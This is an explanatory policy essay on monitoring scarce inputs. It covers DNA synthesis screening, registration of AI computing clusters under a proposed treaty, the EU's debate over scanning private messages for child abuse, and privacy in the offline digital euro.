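Input monitoring means watching the scarce materials or equipment that a dangerous act needs, rather than people at large. Governments already do this for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It can do this without monitoring what people say at home. Several states have built bombs anyway, but no private group has.

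Input monitoring works under three conditions. The input has to be scarce, in the sense that dangerous projects need it but most people don't. It should come from few suppliers, so that inspectors can track it from the factory. And substitutes have to be slow to develop, because once people can get the same result from something common, the monitoring either fails or has to cover the common thing too. A Type-1 vulnerability that needed only glass, metal and a battery would fail the first condition. Synthetic DNA and AI chips currently meet all three to some degree, but substitutes for both are developing.

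### How a company screens a DNA order

Biologists order custom DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. In 2002 researchers made infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, and within a few years private companies were developing software to check orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Synthetic DNA then cost more than $10 per base pair (one "letter" of the sequence), and the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

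The software compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 American framework required companies to check every stretch of 200 letters. They could exempt sequences that come from a dangerous organism but pose no known risk. If the software finds a match, a specialist often has to decide whether it matters.

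The company also checks the customer, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The US health department's guidance, ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that companies verify that anyone receiving a sequence of concern is legitimate. It also recommends that customers who pass such DNA on do the same, and that everyone involved keep records.

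Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen orders and account for an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. That makes the industry concentrated enough to monitor, but companies that screen bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid.

### Checking a sequence without reading it

Screening DNA orders can expose any valuable research in a customer's order, as well as a detailed list of hazards that could help an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that protects both.

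The system's developers cut the sequences of known hazards into short pieces, many of them 30 letters long. They add predicted variants of some pieces and remove any that also occur in harmless organisms. The DNA company's software cuts each order the same way, so screening is a search for identical pieces.

The company and the database could hide the pieces with a hash function, which converts each one into a code that is hard to reverse. But DNA has only four letters, so there are 4^30, or about 10^18, possible 30-letter pieces. Someone with enough computing power could hash them all and look up which piece produced each code.

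SecureDNA prevents this by adding a secret key, *k*, which neither the company nor the database holds. In the standard version of this technique, the company converts a piece of DNA into a number *M*, raises it to a random power *b*, and sends *M*^*b* to separate key servers. The servers raise that to the power *k* and send back *M*^(*bk*). The company then reverses its own step, which leaves *M*^*k*, and sends this to the database. The database stores every hazard in the same form, so a dangerous piece produces two equal numbers. (The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result.)

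The key servers receive only randomly disguised numbers, and the database never receives the DNA sequence. The database's operator can still learn the length of the order and, if there is a match, which hazardous pieces matched. To protect the key, the developers split it among several servers. With five servers, for example, any three could do the calculation together, and a thief would have to break into three before the key shares are next scheduled to change. The servers also limit how many pieces a company can submit, which stops it from reconstructing the hazard list by trial and error. This is a working example of structured transparency, since the company learns whether an order is dangerous and the overseer learns little else.

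Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be refused, and authorised laboratories could present a certificate to get what they need. Bostrom's surveillance tag, by comparison, could raise millions of false alarms a day. DNA screening is a much easier task because it covers only people who order DNA and examines only their orders.

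The test measured false alarms on ordinary orders, so it can't show how often the system would miss a dangerous one. Companies also don't have to use SecureDNA unless a law or a customer requires it.

### What the rules require in late 2026

In a May 2025 order, the White House promised to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned that the order left the framework's status uncertain. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

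The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violations can make an institution ineligible for federal funding for up to five years.

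The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since Baum and colleagues found that a $50 computer could run SecureDNA's software for such a machine. But the requirement does not apply to the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to offer to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it, according to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

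The policy also does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a later president could withdraw the policy.

Only a statute could close these gaps. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which went to committee. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind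 and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. These manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

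Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the EU to screen, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

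### How long DNA will remain a useful checkpoint

DNA screening will lose value if people can make dangerous pathogens without ordering the DNA that companies now check. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that researchers can already alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

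The non-profit Sentinel Bio has funded and promoted DNA screening for years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that recent technical advances make screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. They are supporting improved screening and expect it to work, but admit that it might one day become "less robust than we previously hoped". They also say that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

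Sentinel Bio has responded by looking for other things to monitor. It has started a programme on live pathogens, automated laboratories and contract research companies, and it wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. Each of these concerns a specialised trade, and none requires a camera in anyone's home. Most people who try to grow a virus fail for lack of skill, as the 2026 trial with novices found, so several imperfect checks may together be enough for some time. But the programme shows how monitoring tends to expand once a single input stops being a reliable barrier.

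### Registering large computing clusters

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can count these chips and estimate how much computation they perform, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore regulate computing power. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

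Proposed treaties usually limit the total number of operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several of them. Under one, only a joint international laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Another would reserve models above 10^24 operations for an international consortium.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. They believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like today's methods. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to its development until researchers know how to build it safely.

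Under the draft, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Clusters of 16 H100s or fewer could stay unregistered. The limit is based on computing speed and memory, so fewer than 16 newer chips could exceed it. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. Owners of larger clusters could keep them and continue to run existing models, but inspectors would check that they were not secretly training new ones.

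The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and may be monitored, while anyone may do smaller ones. These thresholds fit the limit on chips, since 16 H100s running at half their theoretical top speed, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

Chips come from fewer suppliers than DNA does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, but doing so takes years and is hard to hide.

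Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They therefore think a limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

A limit on chips becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this effect by comparing models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them and isolating the gains from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

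The table shows how each rate would affect a limit of 16 chips. The middle columns give the number of chips that would have been needed at the start to match what 16 can do later. The last two columns give the limit regulators would have to adopt to keep the same capability out of reach.

| Years later | 16 chips match (threefold) | 16 chips match (sixfold) | Equivalent limit (threefold) | Equivalent limit (sixfold) |
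|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 48 | 96 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 144 | 576 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 432 | 3,456 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

At the sixfold rate, the equivalent limit falls to the speed of a single H100 in about 19 months. After three years it is lower than the speed of a high-end gaming card, so regulators would have to register home computers.

These rates are averages, and progress may be uneven. A method that makes a huge training run more efficient might do less for a small one. An agreement that limited large experiments would probably also slow the discovery of better methods. But a single breakthrough can equal years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

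Thresholds in existing laws become less effective in the same way. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. If the sixfold rate continued, a model that needed that much in 2026 would need only 10^24 about two and a half years later. Someone could then train it in two years on 16 unregistered H100s. At the threefold rate, the drop to 10^24 would take about four years.

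Even so, a threshold that erodes can give governments time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears on a cluster of 100,000 chips. It would take almost five years at the sixfold rate, or eight at the threefold rate, before 16 chips could produce it in the same training time. Governments could use those years to repair vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines.

Accepting the remaining risk is reasonable if defences can catch up in that time, but not if one small group could use the capability to cause a catastrophe that nobody can defend against. In that case regulators would have to either keep lowering the limit or slow the research that makes training more efficient. Lowering the limit would make the clusters harder to find, and the limit would eventually cover consumer computers.

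### From monitoring chips to monitoring researchers

Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on methods for training it outside monitored facilities, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

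Where a topic is banned, governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing research on it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work. They could also place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Even this larger group is less than one in 100,000 of the world's population, so monitoring all of them would be far from monitoring everyone. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few of them might develop a different approach on ordinary hardware. Research is harder to monitor than chips because ideas don't have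 to pass through a factory in Taiwan.

The restriction would also be severe for the people it covers. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. AI research has far more practitioners and peaceful uses than bomb design, so a ban on publishing it would need much stronger justification.

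### Whether chip monitoring would spread

Opponents of chip monitoring fear that it would lead to general surveillance. Developers are learning to train models on chips in different places connected by the internet. If that becomes efficient, inspectors who watch only large data centres will miss some training, and governments may respond with more intrusive monitoring. Methods for checking what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's data are also unfinished, and a government in a hurry might not wait for them. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential design in 2023, in which chips keep evidence of the training they perform, but he presented it as a set of open problems.

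Opponents also worry that a government with the power to decide which AI systems may exist could use it to weaken its critics. If people come to depend on AI for most important work, officials could do this by suppressing systems they dislike, without reading anyone's messages.

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse their agreement's central registers and its tracking of researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first controlled a superintelligent AI, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. They also argue that acting early keeps monitoring narrow, because once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, inspectors have to watch how people use AI as well as how developers train it. Open release makes the problem harder to contain, since governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

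The dispute depends largely on how quickly training becomes cheaper. If progress is slow, governments can monitor a few thousand data centres for decades and leave everyone else alone. If progress continues at the sixfold rate, opponents are right that monitoring chips will not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues agree, but they say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and that doing so would be morally undesirable. Their solution is to monitor researchers more closely instead of people at home, which works only if the ban on research holds.

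Much also depends on who can change the limits. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately lower the chip threshold or widen the research ban for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The change would become permanent only if an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, approved it. No parliament would have to vote on it, nor would the other countries that had signed. The treaty would protect unmonitored computers better if it set a minimum threshold, well above what households own, and required every member state to ratify any reduction below it.

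## The EU's message-scanning law and the exemption for encryption

Anyone with a phone can share images of child abuse, so governments can't stop it by tracking a scarce input, the way they can track synthetic DNA or AI chips. Someone has to examine private messages to find the images in them, and since 2020 the European Union has argued about who may do this and whether it should include end-to-end encrypted messages, which the company carrying them cannot read. Opponents of the planned law, the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, call it "Chat Control".

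### A permission that keeps expiring

EU law forbids companies from inspecting private messages unless it makes an exception. The rule is in the ePrivacy Directive, which did not originally cover webmail or messaging apps, and some companies had scanned these services for abuse images for years. The directive has covered them since 21 December 2020, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress note for member states' ambassadors. An interim regulation allowed voluntary scanning again from 3 August 2021. Legislators meant it to last until they agreed on a permanent law, and in 2024 they extended it to 3 April 2026.

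The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. It would have let authorities order a service to search for abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The orders could have covered services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In 2023 the Parliament voted to protect encrypted messages and to allow only court orders aimed at particular users.

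The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, did not agree on their own position until November 2025. They dropped compulsory scanning and asked to make voluntary scanning permanent, as CADE explains in *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules tackling online child sexual*. Paulic reports in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* that Magnus Brunner, the home affairs commissioner, was disappointed and preferred the Parliament's version, which kept compulsory orders.

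The Commission asked for a two-year extension of the interim permission, which was about to expire. The Parliament would agree only to a much narrower permission, and talks with the Council failed. On 26 March 2026 members of the Parliament rejected the extension. They had first voted, by a majority of one, against letting software assess unknown material, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the law (quoted in a later update to Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). The permission lapsed on 3 April.

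The Council then sent the Parliament a new regulation modelled on the old one. It had never done this after the Parliament rejected a proposal in such circumstances. Because this was a second reading, opponents needed a majority of all members, or 361 votes, to stop the regulation. On 9 July, 314 members voted against it and 276 voted for it, according to Breyer's *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026). Governments adopted the regulation later that month, and it allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. Apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

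This history partly supports Alston and Carugati's theory that limits on monitoring tend not to last. The expiry date forced a vote, and the permission ended. But governments restored it in less than four months, through a vote in which every abstention or absence helped the supporters. The procedure was legitimate, because the treaties provide for it and elected governments backed the result, but it made scanning easier to restore than to stop.

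### How the software finds abuse

*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, scan messages under the interim rules. The companies mostly look for copies of images already confirmed as abuse. In a 2023 report, the European Commission named Microsoft's PhotoDNA as the most widely used tool for this. Facebook uses PDQ for photographs and a related tool for videos.

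PDQ shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values and calculates 256 numbers that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. It records whether each number is above or below the median, which produces a fingerprint of 256 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes only a few of these digits. By default, two fingerprints match if they differ in at most 31 digits. If the digits were independent coin tosses, the fingerprints of unrelated pictures would differ in 128 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and an accidental match would be practically impossible. Real photographs share patterns, so accidental matches are more likely than that, but still rare.

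Matching can't find an image that nobody has reported before. For new images, companies use a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on confirmed abuse images and harmless ones, to give each picture a score. The company decides how high a score must be before a person looks at the picture. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also flags more family photographs.

AI makes this second method more important, because image generators can produce any amount of new material that no database contains. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks down abuse images, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

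Software that looks for grooming has to assess a whole conversation, often over several days, for patterns such as an adult asking a child to keep secrets or move to another app. If it makes a mistake, a stranger may read an innocent private conversation.

### What the error rates measure

The Commission published error rates for all three methods in its 2022 impact assessment. It put PhotoDNA's false matches at no more than one in 50 billion. In a test, a classifier made by Thorn, an American non-profit that makes scanning software, found 80 percent of the abuse images, and 99.9 percent of the images it flagged were abuse. Microsoft reported that its grooming-detection tool was 88 percent accurate.

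Most of these figures came from organisations that make or use the tools. The 99.9 percent figure is also a poor guide to real messages, because abuse images are common in a test set but very rare in ordinary messages. For the same reason, most people flagged by Bostrom's tag would be innocent.

Police figures look much worse. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, which passes them to the country concerned. In 2024 Germany's federal police received 205,728 of these reports and judged 99,375 of them, or 48 percent, not criminally relevant. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed abuse material in 852 and classed 471 as false alarms. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that the police had kept files on people they had cleared.

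These results don't contradict the rate for PhotoDNA, which is a share of all images scanned, not images reported. A report can also be useless without a technical error, for instance because the picture is legal in Germany. But the person in it, or the person who sent it, has still had a private message disclosed to the police.

An error can do lasting harm even if the police correct it. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

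The European Commission returned to the subject in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, and points out that the Commission could not link the scanning to convictions. Breyer is a committed opponent of scanning, but the lack of data also weakens the case against it, because nobody can show that the benefits are small.

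The published rates are also a poor guide to how well scanning works against offenders who try to avoid detection. In 2022 researchers at Imperial College London tested several matching methods and could alter more than 99.9 percent of images so that they looked much the same but no longer matched. Current AI models probably judge pictures and conversations better than the tools of 2022 did. That should reduce mistakes, but companies would still be examining the messages of people nobody suspects.

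### Scanning before encryption

A company that cannot read encrypted messages could still check them on the user's phone before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning. Apple announced a similar system for photographs in August 2021 but did not launch it. iPhones would have compared photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to Apple's storage service. Apple would have learned nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them.

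Apple's plan was a form of structured transparency, much like SecureDNA's method of checking DNA orders. But within weeks researchers had extracted the matching software from the phones and created pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and later explained that such scanning could create new openings for attackers and lead to demands for broader surveillance.

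Client-side scanning would put a detector on hundreds of millions of personal phones, whereas SecureDNA's customers are companies that handle DNA. The phones' owners could not check the list, because it contains only fingerprints and the images behind them are illegal to possess, so a government could add a banned political cartoon without their knowledge. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts that security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread over everyone's devices. The IWF, however, considers the matching of known images effective and compatible with privacy.

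*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists published an open letter in December 2026 urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. More than 500 researchers had signed a similar letter in September 2025. They argued that no available software could search hundreds of millions of people's messages for abuse images with acceptable accuracy, and that scanning on the device undermines the protection encryption is meant to provide.

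The argument about accuracy is strong for new images and grooming but much weaker for known images, where accidental matches are rare. The argument about encryption applies even to a perfect detector, because once a phone reports some messages to a third party, its owner has to trust whoever decides which messages it reports.

### What scanning does for children

For many victims, abuse continues as long as people share pictures of it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection surveyed 150 survivors in 2017, and nearly 70 percent of those who answered the question feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. Others suffer because of images they themselves sent. NCMEC knows of at least 36 teenage boys who have killed themselves since 2021 after someone blackmailed them with sexual pictures.

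Reports from companies also help the police find people who are abusing children. Michael Seto and colleagues (2011) combined studies of men who had committed online sexual offences, mostly involving abuse images. About 12 percent had an official record of sexual offences against a victim in person. In a smaller group of studies based on the men's own accounts, about 55 percent admitted to such an offence. Britain's National Crime Agency says that police there arrest about 800 suspects and protect about 1,200 children a month, and that company reports are a vital source of leads.

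The periods when scanning lost its legal basis might show how much detection depends on scanning. In its June 2026 note, the Council of the European Union warned that the latest lapse endangered children but gave no count of reports. The first lapse provides better evidence. Facebook stopped scanning Europeans' messages in December 2020, though some other companies continued, and NCMEC's reports relating to the EU fell by 58 percent over the next 18 weeks.

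That fall is too large to dismiss, but the number of real cases reaching the police probably fell by less. When Facebook examined the material it had reported worldwide in October and November 2020, more than 90 percent was the same as, or very similar to, material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half. Losing a thousand reports of the same video therefore does not mean losing a thousand chances to rescue a child. Still, each copy has a sender, and Seto's results suggest that some of those senders are abusing children. A count of rescued children or convicted abusers would be better evidence than a count of reports, but the Commission has none that it can tie to scanning.

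### Everyone's messages or a suspect's

Tar (2026) reports in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law as detection remains* that negotiators had agreed on almost everything except detection by the end of June 2026. The provisional text covers encrypted services, although accounts of the agreement often describe encrypted messages as outside the law. These services do not have to decrypt messages or give anyone access, but they must take measures against any risk of abuse they identify.

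The main dispute is therefore about messages that companies can read. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament wants to limit searches to known images in particular users' accounts and to require a judge's approval. At least nine governments want to let companies search all users' messages for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary insist on including grooming.

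The governments also disagree about compulsory searches. Some oppose orders against particular users, and others oppose orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning, according to a Council document summarised in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). The Council's negotiators therefore had no mandate in September to accept the Parliament's model for private messages. They thought some governments might accept safeguards such as search plans and later review, provided these did not delay voluntary scanning.

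A targeted search needs a suspect, and scanning everyone's messages is one way police find suspects. Without it, the first lead has to come from a victim, another user, an undercover officer or a seized device. That can work well. In 2025 an international investigation shut down Kidflix, a video site with 1.8 million registered users. Police identified 1,393 suspects, arrested 79 people and protected 39 children. But the investigation took about three years and identified fewer than one in a thousand of the site's users.

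Limiting scanning to known images involves a similar trade-off. It would spare most innocent people from being wrongly flagged, because matching is the most accurate method. But a new image is more likely to show a child who is being abused now, so excluding them would miss some of the most valuable discoveries.

Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Parliament's Green group, argues that the courts would strike down any law that allows mass surveillance. Her view has some legal support. In 2023 the Council's own lawyers warned that the scanning orders proposed by the Commission risked compromising the essence of the right to privacy. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not require a messaging service to weaken encryption for all its users. The warning and the ruling both concerned legal requirements, so neither settles whether companies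 may choose to scan unencrypted messages. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, thinks this difference is irrelevant because scanning people's messages without suspicion is unlawful even when a company does it voluntarily.

The encryption exemption is not yet secure. On 1 December 2026 the French outlet Contexte published a proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The bar association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. No authority could force a company to use it, but a company could add it to an app that hundreds of millions of people already use.

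The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their negotiating mandate. The final round of talks is due on 8 December, and Reuter considers a deal far from certain. If the talks fail, the interim permission will continue until April 2028.

### An exempt space that anyone can enter

Anyone can use encrypted messaging, including the offenders who most want to hide. If a law allows scanning only of unencrypted messages, those offenders will know to switch to encrypted services, so over time the scanning is likely to catch mainly careless people.

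Bostrom's objection to exemptions is strongest when missing one attacker could end civilisation. Child abuse is a grave and common crime, but its total harm grows with the number of offenders, so catching half of them would prevent a great deal of suffering even if the other half used encryption. An exemption is therefore more reasonable to accept here. Doing nothing is also harder to defend, because children are suffering now, whereas the weapon Bostrom imagines may never exist.

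Companies largely decide how much messaging is exempt. In December 2023 Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger, without a vote by any legislature. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports worldwide in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of grouping reports. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 29.2 million incidents, a fall of 19 percent, which NCMEC attributes partly to encryption. These figures don't measure how much abuse went undetected because of encryption, but it is hard to believe that none did.

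An encrypted service can still act on what it sees outside the messages. WhatsApp checks profile and group pictures against known abuse images and acts on reports from users, who can forward the messages they received. It says it bans more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing abuse material. The provisional EU text includes a duty to reduce risks, which could require more services to take these steps without weakening anyone's encryption.

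WhatsApp also limits groups to 1,024 members and restricts how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. It can apply both limits without reading any messages. The limits slow mass distribution, but ten offenders in a private group can still exchange as many files as they like.

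## Cash and the offline digital euro: an unmonitored space with a size limit

Governments can limit the size of secret payments, just as WhatsApp limits forwarding. The European Union will soon limit the size of cash payments, and its lawmakers are designing a digital currency that would let people make small payments in person without a bank or the state learning about them.

### What cash hides, and from whom

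When someone buys a book with a banknote, neither her bank nor the government learns what she bought. The bookseller sees her, and a camera may record her. Her bank knows how much she withdrew, and the shop's bank knows how much the shop deposited. Banknotes carry serial numbers that sorting machines can read. If banks recorded which notes they gave to whom, software could match some withdrawals to later deposits. The privacy of cash therefore depends partly on the fact that banks don't generally keep such records.

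Governments mostly monitor large cash transactions. American banks have had to report those above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a crime. The threshold stayed the same for more than fifty years while prices rose about eightfold, so the reports now cover much smaller sums in real terms. A fixed limit on computing power has the opposite effect, because people can do more below it each year.

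From July 2027, businesses in the EU may not make or accept cash payments above €10,000, even in linked instalments. Private individuals can still pay each other more than that in cash, for example for a used car. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note on offline transaction limits* (2025) explains that member states may set lower limits if they have a legitimate reason. Several already do.

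Cash use is also falling without any ban. According to surveys by the European Central Bank (ECB), people in the euro area used cash for 52 percent of their in-person purchases in 2024, down from 79 percent in 2016. Each payment made by card instead of cash creates a new record.

### The digital euro's two modes

The digital euro would be electronic money that the euro area's central banks issue and people hold through a bank or another payment provider. The version that the European Parliament (2026) took into negotiations has two modes. An online payment moves money between accounts in a settlement system that the central banks run. An offline payment moves money directly between two local storage devices held close together, such as phones or cards, without an internet connection or a third party. Anyone who loses a device loses the money on it.

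| Who is looking | Online payment | Offline payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | The customer's identity, balance and transactions | Who holds the device, and the amount, time and account each time she loads or unloads money |
| Central bank | Account numbers, pseudonyms and amounts, but no names | The device's number, to check for counterfeit money |
| Police and financial investigators | What the provider knows, through its reports of suspicious activity or a lawful request | Loading and unloading records on request, and past payments only if the user chose to save them on a device that investigators obtain |

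A provider would therefore learn about as much from the offline mode as a bank learns when a customer uses a cash machine.

Online payments would be less private from the central bank than the lack of names suggests. The provider can match each pseudonym to a person, and spending patterns can also identify people. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card records, with names removed, for 1.1 million people. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them. The central bank's records would not list shops by name, but someone who knew the shops' account numbers could identify many of them. The Parliament wants the system to use methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that a payment is valid without revealing who made it.

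The offline mode would give customers more privacy than companies. Under the Parliament's text, a company must normally move its digital euros into an ordinary account within 24 hours, and the provider records the amount. A tax inspector could compare those records with the company's declared sales without learning who its customers were.

### Preventing people from spending the same money twice

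Anyone can copy a digital file, so a dishonest user might try to pay two people with the same euro. The settlement system prevents this online by checking the payer's balance, but when the payment is offline, the payer's own device has to block the second payment.

The Parliament's text requires tamper-resistant hardware and software but leaves the detailed design to the ECB. In a typical system of this kind, each user has a protected chip that stores the balance and a secret key for signing messages. When one user pays another, their chips first check that each is genuine. The payer's chip then subtracts the amount and signs a message that works only once, and the recipient's chip verifies the message before adding the money. The chip accepts no other changes to the balance, so its owner can't restore an earlier one.

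Someone who copied a chip's key could create money. The central banks might eventually notice that people had unloaded more offline money than they had loaded, but without payment records they would struggle to find the source. The Parliament wants double spending and counterfeiting to be no more common than with cash. That is a demanding standard, since the ECB counted only about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine notes in 2024. A cap on each device helps, because no single recipient can take much forged money.

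The two institutions also differ on how the system should check that an offline payment is genuine. Freshfields' *Europe’s digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026) reports that the Council has added specific rules for this, while the Parliament prefers other safeguards. The choice affects privacy because a device that sends more data to help catch forgers is less like cash.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

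The Council adopted its position on the digital euro on 19 December 2025. The Parliament's economic committee approved its own in June 2026, by 43 votes to 14. According to The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament votes to open negotiations on the digital euro* (2026), two right-wing groups challenged the decision to open talks, which led to a vote of the full Parliament. On 9 July, the same day it failed to stop the message-scanning rules, the Parliament backed the talks by 416 votes to 169, with 22 abstentions.

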